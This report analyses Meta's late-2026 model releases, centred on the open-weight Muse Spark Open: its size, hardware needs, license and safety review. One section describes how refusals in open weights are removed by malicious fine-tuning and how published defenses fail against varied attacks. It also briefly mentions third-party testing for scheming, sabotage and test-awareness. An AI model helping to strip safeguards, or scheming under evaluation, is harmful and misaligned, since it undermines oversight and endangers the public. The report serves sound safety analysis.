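On September 2, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 through its API and Muse Code, at the same price as version 1.2. Wang called it Meta's biggest improvement so far. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he said the model used about 25% fewer tokens for the same work and asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Meta held back the version that reasons longest until it had finished more safety tests. Wang told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety.

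Artificial Analysis gave the model 62 on its index, ahead of OpenAI's models and behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 61 in August but still ranked above the model, so some of Meta's eight-point rise since then may come from changes in the scoring. Even so, Meta ranked closer to the top than at any time since Wang arrived.

SiliconANGLE reported that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights. Constantin (2026) reported the same in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, although the article's summary line says that Meta "will not say", which sounds more like a refusal. European law gave Meta little incentive to release them, because its exemption for open-source models excludes those classed as posing systemic risk. Meta also had more to lose from a release than before, because it was now selling one of the strongest models on the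 market.

Wang said Meta still planned to release the weights of version 1.2. More than three weeks after the promise, Meta had not released them. Its next open-weight release, Muse Spark Open, came in October.

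## Muse Spark Open is released and Muse Wonder stays closed, October

Meta next released Muse Wonder, its strongest model so far, on October 12, 2026, with closed weights. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of a model it had been selling since August.

In August, Meta had promised to open that model within "the next few weeks", as Ars Technica put it, but it took more than nine weeks. When the open model came out, it was already behind two closed models that Meta had released in the meantime: first Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang described to Axios as "very competitive with frontier models", and then Muse Wonder.

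### Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

Meta built the two Wonder models for agents, which carry out long tasks for a user. Its *Muse Wonder* announcement emphasizes two abilities. With "Active Memory", a model keeps details about a user between conversations and recalls them when they matter. With "Active Focus", it keeps working on a hard task, tries other approaches when one fails, and checks with the user before any important step.

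| | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | October 12 | October 12 | October 15 |
| Access through an API | From Meta, for a fee | None | From seven other services |
| Access through Muse Code | Yes | Subscribers only | Yes, on the user's own machines |
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Open |

Meta also wants to use Wonder in Muse, a personal agent it launched in September that works across a person's apps and continues tasks in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*). Subscribers will be the first to get Wonder in Muse. Meta says it will later use Wonder to develop specialized models for all Muse users.

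This release order fits poorly with Zuckerberg's August essay, which argued that a superintelligent lawyer makes justice fairer only if everybody has one. With Wonder, paying users get the best model, and everyone else will eventually get something derived from it.

Muse Wonder is also much more expensive than Meta's earlier models. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it at $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The programming job that cost $7.95 with Muse Spark 1.1 would cost $29.60 with Muse Wonder: $8 for 2 million new input tokens, $1.60 for 8 million cached tokens and $20 for 1 million output tokens. In July, Zuckerberg had called other laboratories' prices "very extreme", but Wonder's output price is only a fifth lower than the $25 that Anthropic was then charging for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta still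 offers Muse Spark 1.3 at the old price.

Wonder's results help explain what Meta thinks it can charge. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, places the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and considers them similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta claims the best results on several tests of agents, memory and coding. Both assessments can be right, since a model can lead on the tasks its developer focused on and still come second overall.

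Meta again released a product before its safety documentation, though it had promised in its April framework to publish a safety report with every frontier release. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* says Meta trained the models to protect private information and refuse harmful requests, and that a full report with more safety evaluations will come "soon".

### A larger base model

Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center, and describes them as the next step on the scaling ladder it introduced in April. Their base models (the networks before post-training) are larger than Muse Spark's.

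Meta offers some evidence that the larger base model matters. It divided its tests into tasks similar to those used in post-training and unfamiliar tasks, then ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate as effort increased. But when the two did equally well on familiar tasks, Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar ones. Meta concludes that post-training carries over to new situations better when the base model is stronger.

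The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two models may also differ in how Meta post-trained them, and Meta decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar. The conclusion is still plausible, and it affects developers who want to adapt an open model, because their fine-tuning is a form of post-training. If Meta is right, that fine-tuning would carry over best on the Wonder base, which they can't download.

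Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance when discussing the company's choices. Meta may also want to control the price. It is the only company on ModelIndex.ai's list that sells access to Muse Wonder, so no other host can undercut it.

### The design of Muse Spark Open

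Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. It is about twice the size of the largest model whose weights Meta had published before.

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 29.6 billion |
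| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion |

Muse Spark Open uses about a nineteenth of its network to process each token. It is almost 28 times as large as Muse Glimmer but needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. It has twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model and needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token.

The model accepts text, images and audio, has a context of a million tokens, and reasons before answering. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's team for the PyTorch machine learning software, the model can also follow video with sound. Meta trained it to browse the web, operate computers and phones through their screens, and divide work among subagents. Before it acts, it writes a separate commentary on what it intends to do, which gives the user a chance to notice a mistake.

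Someone who downloads the weights needs other software to carry out those actions. Meta used Muse Code for this, with the model running entirely on Macs. In one test, the agent fixed bugs and added features to Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. In another, it operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, going through footage frame by frame to pick the strongest moments and crop them for a vertical screen. Meta chose these demonstrations, so they show that the setup works but not how often it fails.

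### Which Muse Spark is it?

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model a new name and no version number. Because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3, many observers suspected it was version 1.3 with its abilities damaged by safety training. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be a safety-tuned version 1.2, since Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2.

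The title of the PyTorch team's post calls the model Muse Spark 1.2, which answers most of the question. According to the post, the open version builds on the August release, with more safety post-training to help it better resist misuse without filters around it. The file name of the preview image for Meta's announcement also includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

The same post says that Muse Spark Open "shares the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3". This is compatible with the title because Meta pre-trained one base model and post-trained it in two ways, producing version 1.2 in August and version 1.3 in September. It then gave version 1.2 the additional safety training.

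So Muse Spark 1.3 is better than the open model because of what Meta did after pre-training. An outside team with enough money and skill could try to close the gap by post-training the open model. It would need its own practice tasks and way of rewarding good answers, because Meta did not publish the ones it used for version 1.3.

The shared base also indicates the size of Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had kept secret. Post-training does not normally change a model's size, so Muse Spark 1.3 presumably also has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active. Competitors can use those numbers to estimate Meta's cost of running the model, which it sells for $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta did not say whether the April model, which it called "small and fast by design", used the same base.

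### What the safety training cost

According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download, scores one point below Muse Spark 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap is small enough that the August results for version 1.2 are a reasonable first guide to the open model.

But a model that refuses more questions about biology or hacking could become much less useful to a laboratory or a security team even if its average score barely changes.

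Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Lambert agrees, but ranks it behind the best Chinese models. Muse Spark 1.2 already trailed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in August, two months before the open release.

### How much memory it needs

Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as able to run at home on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Whether it fits in their memory depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. Meta released the model with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so its 816 billion parameters need 1,632 gigabytes. Halving the number of bits per parameter halves the memory needed.

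| Format | Memory for all the weights | Active weights read per token | Most tokens per second at 1.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,632 GB | 84 GB | 14 |
| 8 bits | 816 GB | 42 GB | 29 |
| Exactly 4 bits | 408 GB | 21 GB | 57 |
| Apple's 4-bit version | About 493 GB | About 25 GB | 47 |

The figure of 493 gigabytes comes from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), which describes tests of the model on Mac Studios. That is about 4.8 bits per parameter. Apple used a format called NVFP4, which stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, raising the average to 4.5 bits. Some parts of the network probably keep higher precision, which would account for the rest.

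A Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Its graphics processor can use nearly all of that because it shares memory with the rest of the machine, while in most computers the graphics processor has its own smaller memory. The model's 493 gigabytes would leave at most 19 for the operating system, the key-value cache and intermediate results, and Apple says the model does not fit on one machine.

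Two machines together have 1,024 gigabytes, which leaves more than 500 for everything else. They could even hold the weights at 8 bits, but the original 16-bit weights would need four machines.

Compression can also make a model slightly worse. It lowered Muse Glimmer's average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it may lower Muse Spark Open's by more, so the version people run on two Macs may not perform as well as the one Meta tested.

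### How fast it can run

The computer needs fast memory as well as enough of it, because it has to read all the active weights again for every token the model writes. The M5 Ultra can read 1.2 terabytes per second. Apple's 4-bit version has about 25.4 gigabytes of active weights, so one chip could produce at most about 47 tokens per second.

A mixture of experts helps here. If Muse Spark Open were dense, the computer would have to read all 493 gigabytes for every token, which would limit it to about 2.4 tokens per second. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters at 8 bits each. It has less than a sixth as many parameters as Muse Spark Open, but by the same arithmetic its limit is about 9 tokens per second.

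The limit for several Macs depends on how they divide the work. Apple tried two methods:

- In pipeline parallelism, one Mac holds the first half of the network's layers and passes its result to the other, which holds the second half. With a single user, one machine waits while the other works, so the limit stays at about 47 tokens per second.
- In tensor parallelism, every Mac holds a share of each layer and they all work at once. Two machines can read twice as fast as one, for a limit of about 95 tokens per second, and four machines have a limit of about 189.

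In Apple's fastest test, the model produced 36.73 tokens per second on four Macs with a context of 8,192 tokens, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), an article from a Korean site about Apple products. That is about a fifth of the theoretical limit for four machines.

Communication probably accounts for much of the gap. In tensor parallelism, the Macs have to combine their partial results many times for each token, and none can continue until the others have finished. Apple connected them with Thunderbolt 5 cables and used RDMA, which lets one computer access another's memory without going through the operating system. This shortens the delays but doesn't remove them. The chips also need time to read the key-value cache and do the calculations, which the simple limit doesn't include.

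The speed Apple promoted therefore requires twice as many computers as Meta said could run the model at home. Two Macs can run it, but more slowly. KMUG reports that going from two machines to four made generation considerably faster and shortened the wait for the first token.

Apple points out that 36 tokens per second is well above human reading speed. Reading speed is a good standard for a chatbot but less relevant to a coding agent, which writes a great deal that nobody reads. At that rate, a job that requires 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code would take about nine minutes, plus the time to process the input. Apple ran its benchmarks at contexts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, and the longer one is less than 7% of the model's maximum.

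### Who will run it at home?

Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory and two terabytes of storage costs more than $11,000. Apple had not announced a price for the 512-gigabyte version, which Voorhees expected at the end of the year. If he was right, Meta was advertising a setup that customers could not yet buy. The pair of Mac Studios would presumably cost more than $22,000.

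Apple's previous Mac Studio, with the M3 Ultra chip, also came with 512 gigabytes of memory, so two of those could in principle hold the same weights. They read memory at 819 gigabytes per second, about two-thirds as fast as the new model. The new chip makes a bigger difference to the wait before the first token, which depends more on calculation than on memory. On smaller models, Apple found the M5 Ultra up to 4.6 times as fast at that stage.

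Few people would buy these machines to save money. Four Macs at $11,000 each would cost $44,000, enough to buy about 10 billion output tokens from Meta at the price of Muse Spark 1.3. At 36.73 tokens per second, the Macs would have to run continuously for almost nine years to produce that many. The estimate leaves out what Meta charges for input, and the Macs could produce more in total by handling several requests together, but Meta would still be cheaper after accounting for both.

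Privacy and independence, which Zuckerberg promised Llama's users in 2024, are better reasons for this setup, and a law firm or hospital might well pay for them. Voorhees thought the setup suited company budgets for now. The machines need no special wiring. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one M5 Ultra running the smaller models, so four would draw about 1,200 watts, roughly as much as a toaster.

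Most developers will probably rent the model instead. On the first day, it was available through Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Renting gives up some privacy, but customers can switch hosts and keep the same model, which they can't do with Muse Wonder.

### What Meta released and what it kept

Along with the weights, Meta published kernels, small programs that carry out the individual steps of a calculation on a graphics chip. Meta's engineers wrote them in Helion, a language designed to work on chips from different manufacturers. These ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as kernels written specifically for Nvidia's hardware. But on an AMD chip, the model as a whole became only 3% faster. The two results are consistent because making one step four times as fast saves only 3% of the total time if that step took 4% of it.

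For further training, Meta added the model to TorchTitan, a free program for training large models on many chips at once. It supports both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. By a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, retraining all the weights takes about 13 terabytes of memory, or more than 160 data center chips with 80 gigabytes each. Glimmer needs only eight of these chips. Training a small add-on to the model takes much less memory.

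| Part | Did Meta release it? | What the release contains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Muse Spark Open | Yes | A download from Hugging Face and from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| Inference code and kernels | Yes | Helion kernels, and support in the main programs for running open models |
| Support for further training | Yes | A TorchTitan model definition; users bring their own data |
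| Evaluation methods | Yes | A methodology report, with a fuller evaluation report to follow |
| Training data | No | Neither Meta's announcement nor the PyTorch post offers any |
| Full training recipe | No | TorchTitan offers general methods, not the data, settings and rewards Meta used |
| Hosted safeguards | No | The model card advises developers to add their own guardrails |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | No | Paid access through Meta |
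| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | No | Paid access through Meta |

Developers got nearly everything they need to run and adapt the model. They mostly lack what they would need to build another model or to understand how Meta made this one, including how it taught the model to refuse requests. Muse Spark Open is therefore open-weight but not strictly open-source, even apart from its license, which restricts some commercial uses.

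For Muse Spark Open, Meta announced only the post-trained model, whereas with Llama 3 it had also published the base model and a filter model, Llama Guard 3. A researcher who wanted to start from the base model would have to work around everything Meta had added in post-training, including the extra safety behavior.

Others soon began producing their own versions. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, published a conversion called *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. It includes a 4-bit version for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

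## The safety review of the open-weight version

Muse Spark Open is more capable than the model whose weights Meta withheld in April. Meta adapted it from Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 11 points higher than the April model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Meta had rated the April model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and Wang later gave biological risk as one reason for keeping it closed. Meta's reason for considering the October release safe enough therefore cannot be that the model is less capable overall.

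Meta explained its decision in three short paragraphs of the October 15 announcement. The company gave the model extra safety post-training, evaluated it under a new policy called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and concluded that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

### The new framework

The new framework was Meta's third policy on catastrophic risk in 20 months. In July, Meta was still evaluating Muse Spark 1.1 under the second, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the change came between then and mid-October. Meta wrote that the new framework covers "the most severe risks", but in the announcement it did not list them, give the thresholds, or explain what the framework requires for open weights.

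Under the April framework, Meta could publish a model's weights only if the model was rated moderate or lower before safeguards, or had built-in protections that could withstand retraining. If those rules still applied, Muse Spark Open met one of these conditions, but Meta did not say which. Meta may instead have changed the rules, as it did one day before launching the first Muse Spark.

A lower starting rating is possible for biology, because Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 mainly for programming, but it is harder to believe for cybersecurity. The April model got a moderate cybersecurity rating because it could not carry out a complete attack. Meta then spent the summer training its models to do long, multi-step technical jobs, so the April rating is a poor guide to Muse Spark Open.

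| | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark Open (October) |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta approved | A chatbot on Meta's servers | Weights that anyone can download |
| Chemical and biological rating before safeguards | High | Not in the announcement |
| Protections | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring | Trained refusals, with extra safety training |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Not tested | Not mentioned in the announcement |
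| Outside safety testers | Apollo Research, among others | None named in the announcement |
| Full safety report | 20 days after launch | Promised "soon" |

### Who approves a release

Under the April framework, Wang and a director he supervised were the key decision-makers on risk ratings. In August, Zuckerberg promised an additional check. According to Axios, Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) describes the responsible body as a new, independent board committee with the power to audit compliance.

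The committee decides how safe a model has to be, but neither account mentions a requirement that the committee sign off before Meta publishes one. Meta can fix a hosted model if an audit finds a problem, but an audit done after Meta has published the weights can only establish that the company made a mistake.

Heath calls the committee a meaningful but limited check, because Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him choose the board. He thinks its real test will be whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. Meta was under some pressure to release Muse Spark Open because it had promised the model publicly and taken longer than expected. In the October announcement, the company did not mention the committee or name the people who approved the release.

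### The extra safety training

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cleared Contemplating mode for use in Meta AI because the company's existing "multi-layered mitigations" were still adequate. Muse Spark Open comes without the safeguards outside the model, so its safety depends more on the model's own refusals.

The extra training was meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to Meta's model card, which Lambert quotes. Neither the announcement nor the post by Meta's PyTorch team describes the method. Developers usually train a model on dangerous requests, some disguised, along with harmless requests that look similar, and reward it for telling them apart.

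Meta wrote in the announcement that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". In a post for PyTorch, the team called the model "a top open source choice for safety". Neither post includes scores, and Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

Being safer than other open models is not a high standard. In Meta's April tests, two Chinese open models refused fewer than a quarter of the dangerous biology questions, while Meta AI refused nearly all. An open model could be much safer than those two and still have far weaker safeguards than Meta AI.

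A refusal rate from a fixed list of questions would also not measure how much the model could help someone who had removed its refusals, or how it responds to an attacker who keeps changing tactics, an approach that often worked against the April model.

In the model card, Meta also advises developers to use Muse Spark Open as part of a larger system, "with additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". This is sensible advice for a company building a customer service agent, which needs to prevent accidents and misuse by its own users. But an attacker with a private copy has no reason to add guardrails. Companies that host the model can filter requests and close accounts, but each decides how strict to be.

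Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report. The announcement describes that report as "available soon" and links only to the model card and a separate document on evaluation methods. The April report was late too, but Meta could still have changed or withdrawn that model if outside experts had found a serious error. By the time experts can read the report on Muse Spark Open, people will already have copies of the weights.

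### Did Meta test malicious fine-tuning?

Meta has not said in either of its October posts that it tested the open-weight version against attackers who retrain it. It skipped this test for the first Muse Spark because users could not get the weights, a reason that no longer applied. The April framework required Meta to consider such attackers, so the company may have run the test and left the results for the full report. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta expects the model's refusals to survive an attack or thinks the model would be safe enough without them.

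The model's size makes retraining too expensive for most hobbyists, but a company, university or well-funded criminal group could rent the chips to do it. Training a small add-on costs much less than retraining every weight, because the machines mainly need enough memory to hold the model. That takes at least 21 chips with 80 gigabytes each at full precision, or seven in Apple's 4-bit format, plus some extra memory for the training itself.

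Meta also made ordinary fine-tuning easier by supporting it in PyTorch's free training software from the first day. Fine-tuning is one of the main benefits of open weights, but there is no obvious way to keep it from attackers, because the same program can train a model on a hospital's records or on a collection of harmful answers.

### How well safeguards in open weights last

OpenAI faced the same problem before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as it could in biology and hacking. For biology, the model was trained on tasks related to creating biological threats and could use a web browser. For hacking, it was trained on puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a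 hidden piece of text.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a major advance over them.

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals. It judged the release acceptable because, even without them, the model was not capable enough to cross the threshold. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. Muse Spark Open is much newer and larger than gpt-oss, so Meta cannot rely on OpenAI's result.

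Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Some simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to resist it. Others use "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In a 2025 conference paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested prominent defenses and found that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling its training examples, could defeat a defense that had done well in its developers' own tests. A developer's report that a safeguard survived fine-tuning may therefore show only that it survived the attacks the developer tried.

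Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times what earlier defenses withstood. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their unrelated abilities. An attacker has to train such a model on the missing subject, which takes more effort than getting a model to produce information it already contains.

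It is unclear how much filtering would help Meta. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in that experiment, and a large model might infer some of what the filter removed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, and Meta trained Muse Spark Open to browse the web.

Meta also added the extra protection late in development. Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 have the same base model, so the open version did not get a specially filtered base. Meta may have filtered the data for both, since it listed data filtering among its general protections in April. But the April model still did much better than human experts on a test of practical virology, so any filtering Meta had done by then left much relevant knowledge in the model. The extra safety training is post-training, which research has found easier to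 undo than data filtering.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution". Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026.

### The marginal-risk argument

A developer that can't rely on an open model's safeguards to last can still argue that releasing the model makes little difference. Attackers can already download a capable model without safeguards, so another of about the same ability gives them nothing new, while honest developers and researchers gain an option they may prefer.

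This argument fits Muse Spark Open fairly well. Lambert places its performance near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 came out in July and GLM-5.3 in August, both well before Meta's release. If their refusals are as weak as those of the Chinese models Meta tested in April, an attacker would probably choose one of them anyway.

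But these rankings measure general ability, and a model can trail overall while leading in a dangerous subject. This may be true of Muse Spark Open, because Meta put unusual effort into training the April model on health. Meta could settle this by giving Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 the same weapons-related tasks after removing both models' refusals. It made a similar comparison in April between the first Muse Spark and three open models, but did not report one in the October announcement.

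Thinking Machines Lab applied the marginal-risk test to Inkling and found that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It considered the test "important but not sufficient", because a model can make existing dangerous abilities easier to use without adding new ones. The company therefore also assessed how Inkling handled images and sound, how easily people could customize it, and how accessible it was. All three matter for Muse Spark Open, which can follow video with sound, comes with fine-tuning support, and runs on two desktop computers. For example, a model that can watch someone work may be better at coaching them in a laboratory than one that can only read a description.

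The model's popularity may also affect the risk. Lambert observes that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Wider use means more altered copies, including some with the refusals removed, but also more people looking for flaws and building defenses, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Another objection is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open model helps an attacker 5% more than the best one before it. No single release would look important, but after ten the attacker would get 63% more help.

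If developers measure their models against each other's releases, the least cautious one can set the standard for everyone. CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. CFG concedes that those benchmarks did not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests. Still, under a purely marginal test, DeepSeek's release could have given other companies a reason to publish the kind of model Anthropic was worried about.

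Meta's April framework avoided this problem by comparing a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Meta did not say in the October announcement whether the new framework keeps that baseline. If Meta now compares models with existing open ones, that would explain how it could clear a stronger model than the one it had withheld, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the baseline.

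The marginal-risk argument is a good defense of this release, because withholding Muse Spark Open would have done little to stop a determined attacker who could already use Kimi K3. But applying the argument as a general policy would be a mistake, since it would permit almost any model as long as someone else had published a similar one first.

### Outside tests

Outside organizations tested the first Muse Spark, and Apollo Research's finding about the model's awareness of being tested was among the most useful in the April report. But Meta named no outside safety testers when it announced Muse Spark Open. Artificial Analysis has tested the new model independently, but its index measures ability, not resistance to misuse.

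Thinking Machines Lab gave four organizations access to Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people, including children and users at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Scale AI could not play an independent role for Meta, which owns 49% of it, but the other three could.

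Thinking Machines Lab also recommends releasing a model in stages, with monitored API access before the weights, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Meta similarly sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks before publishing the open version, which gave it time to see how people tried to misuse the model. Its announcement did not mention any evidence from that period, and API use could not have shown what happens when someone retrains the weights.

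Outsiders can now run the tests that Meta did not report. Researchers can retrain the model, measure how quickly its refusals disappear, and study the network directly, none of which they can do with Muse Wonder. In its announcement, Meta calls open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field".

### The White House accord

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI for federal review. In June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to such a review.

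On September 29, Meta and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

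The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so Meta has to choose an auditor before it knows exactly what those standards will be. Meta's earlier promises did not provide for outside verification. CFG complained in 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety frameworks, and that Meta had released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own. An auditor with access to Meta's records could check whether the company tested malicious fine-tuning and whether Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. Meta released Muse Spark Open two and a half months before the deadline for hiring auditors, but an audit could still influence whether it opens the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 or a later model.

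## What the Muse Model License allows

Anyone can download Muse Spark Open, but the Muse Model License limits what they may do with it. Meta describes the license in only one sentence of its announcement, saying that the "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. This is a weaker promise than Meta made with Llama, which was free for nearly all developers.

Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) and an account by Lambert, both from the week of the release, describe the terms in more detail. They agree on most points but not on which companies have to negotiate with Meta.

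### The main terms

Developers pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, according to Riley. Lambert adds that the license permits internal research and internal applications. A law firm could therefore run the model on its own machines for its staff without paying Meta.

Products built on the model must carry a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse". A cautious developer can satisfy both accounts by using the longer label, since it contains the shorter one.

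Users also have to agree to an acceptable use policy. Riley reports that it prohibits military uses and uses in critical infrastructure, which usually means things like power grids and water supplies. The military ban is surprising, because Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors in 2024. The ban also removes one advantage of an open American model, which is that an agency could run it on a classified network. But Meta owns the model and can still give the Pentagon separate permission.

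The policy does little for safety. A company with a reputation to protect will follow it, but someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore it, and Meta can't see what people do with private copies.

### Derivatives and outputs

The license still applies when someone modifies the model. Unsloth, for example, lists its compressed version on Hugging Face under the Muse Model License. Otherwise, a company could escape the license by fine-tuning the model slightly and publishing the result under a new name.

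According to Lambert, the terms also apply to the model's outputs. Developers often use a large model to write practice examples, called synthetic data, and train a smaller model on them. Suppose a company generates 100,000 solved programming problems with Muse Spark Open and uses them to train a small coding model. The small model contains none of Meta's weights, but the company may still have to put Meta's label on it and follow Meta's use policy. Lambert says it is legally unclear whether developers can safely use Muse Spark Open this way.

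This is in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, which asked the government to protect distillation. Conditions on outputs are milder than the ban on their use in Llama 2's license, but they still give Meta a claim over what others learn from its model, which is the kind of claim Zuckerberg argued against.

### The $20 million threshold

Some companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Both accounts put the revenue threshold at $20 million, but they differ on the period and on which businesses it covers.

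According to Riley, the rule covers only companies that charge customers for access to a copy they host, once their gross revenue for 12 months exceeds $20 million. Lambert writes that it applies to companies deploying the model, a description that isn't limited to hosting, if they make more than $20 million a month across their entire business. That is $240 million a year, twelve times the threshold Riley gives.

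| Company | Riley's account | Lambert's account |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm with $5 million a year, model inside its product | Free | Free |
| Software firm with $300 million a year, model inside its product | Free | Separate license |
| Hosting company with $50 million a year | Separate agreement | Free |
| Hosting company with $1 billion a year | Separate agreement | Separate license |

Riley is more likely to be right about which businesses the rule covers. He explicitly distinguishes hosting the model from building it into a product, while Lambert summarizes the rule briefly in a list of complaints. Lambert's explanation also suggests that the rule applies to hosting, since he says other developers of open models use such thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn.

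There is less evidence about the period. "Gross revenue over a 12-month period" sounds like contract language, which slightly favors Riley's account. A hosting company with annual gross revenue between $20 million and $240 million should have a lawyer check that clause before it sells anything, because the two accounts lead to opposite conclusions for a company of that size.

### A hobbyist, a small firm and a large host

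A hobbyist with two Mac Studios can run the model, retrain it and publish the result, which has to stay under Meta's license. If the hobbyist earns nothing from it, neither version of the revenue threshold matters. The main legal uncertainty would come from using the model's answers to train another model.

A firm with 20 employees and $5 million in annual revenue could add the model to its bookkeeping software without paying Meta a fee, but it would have to display the label. It should also check who its customers are. Selling the software to a bakery would be fine, but selling it to an electricity company might break the policy, depending on whether the policy covers everything such a company does or only the systems that keep the power on.

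The firm would also have to watch how its product develops. If it runs the bookkeeping software on its own servers and customers use it through a browser, it is still selling bookkeeping. If it adds a general chat window that passes almost any request to the model, it starts to look like a company selling hosted access. The distinction doesn't matter while the firm's revenue is $5 million a year. On Riley's account, it could matter once revenue passed $20 million, even if the chat window earned very little, because the threshold appears to count the whole company's revenue.

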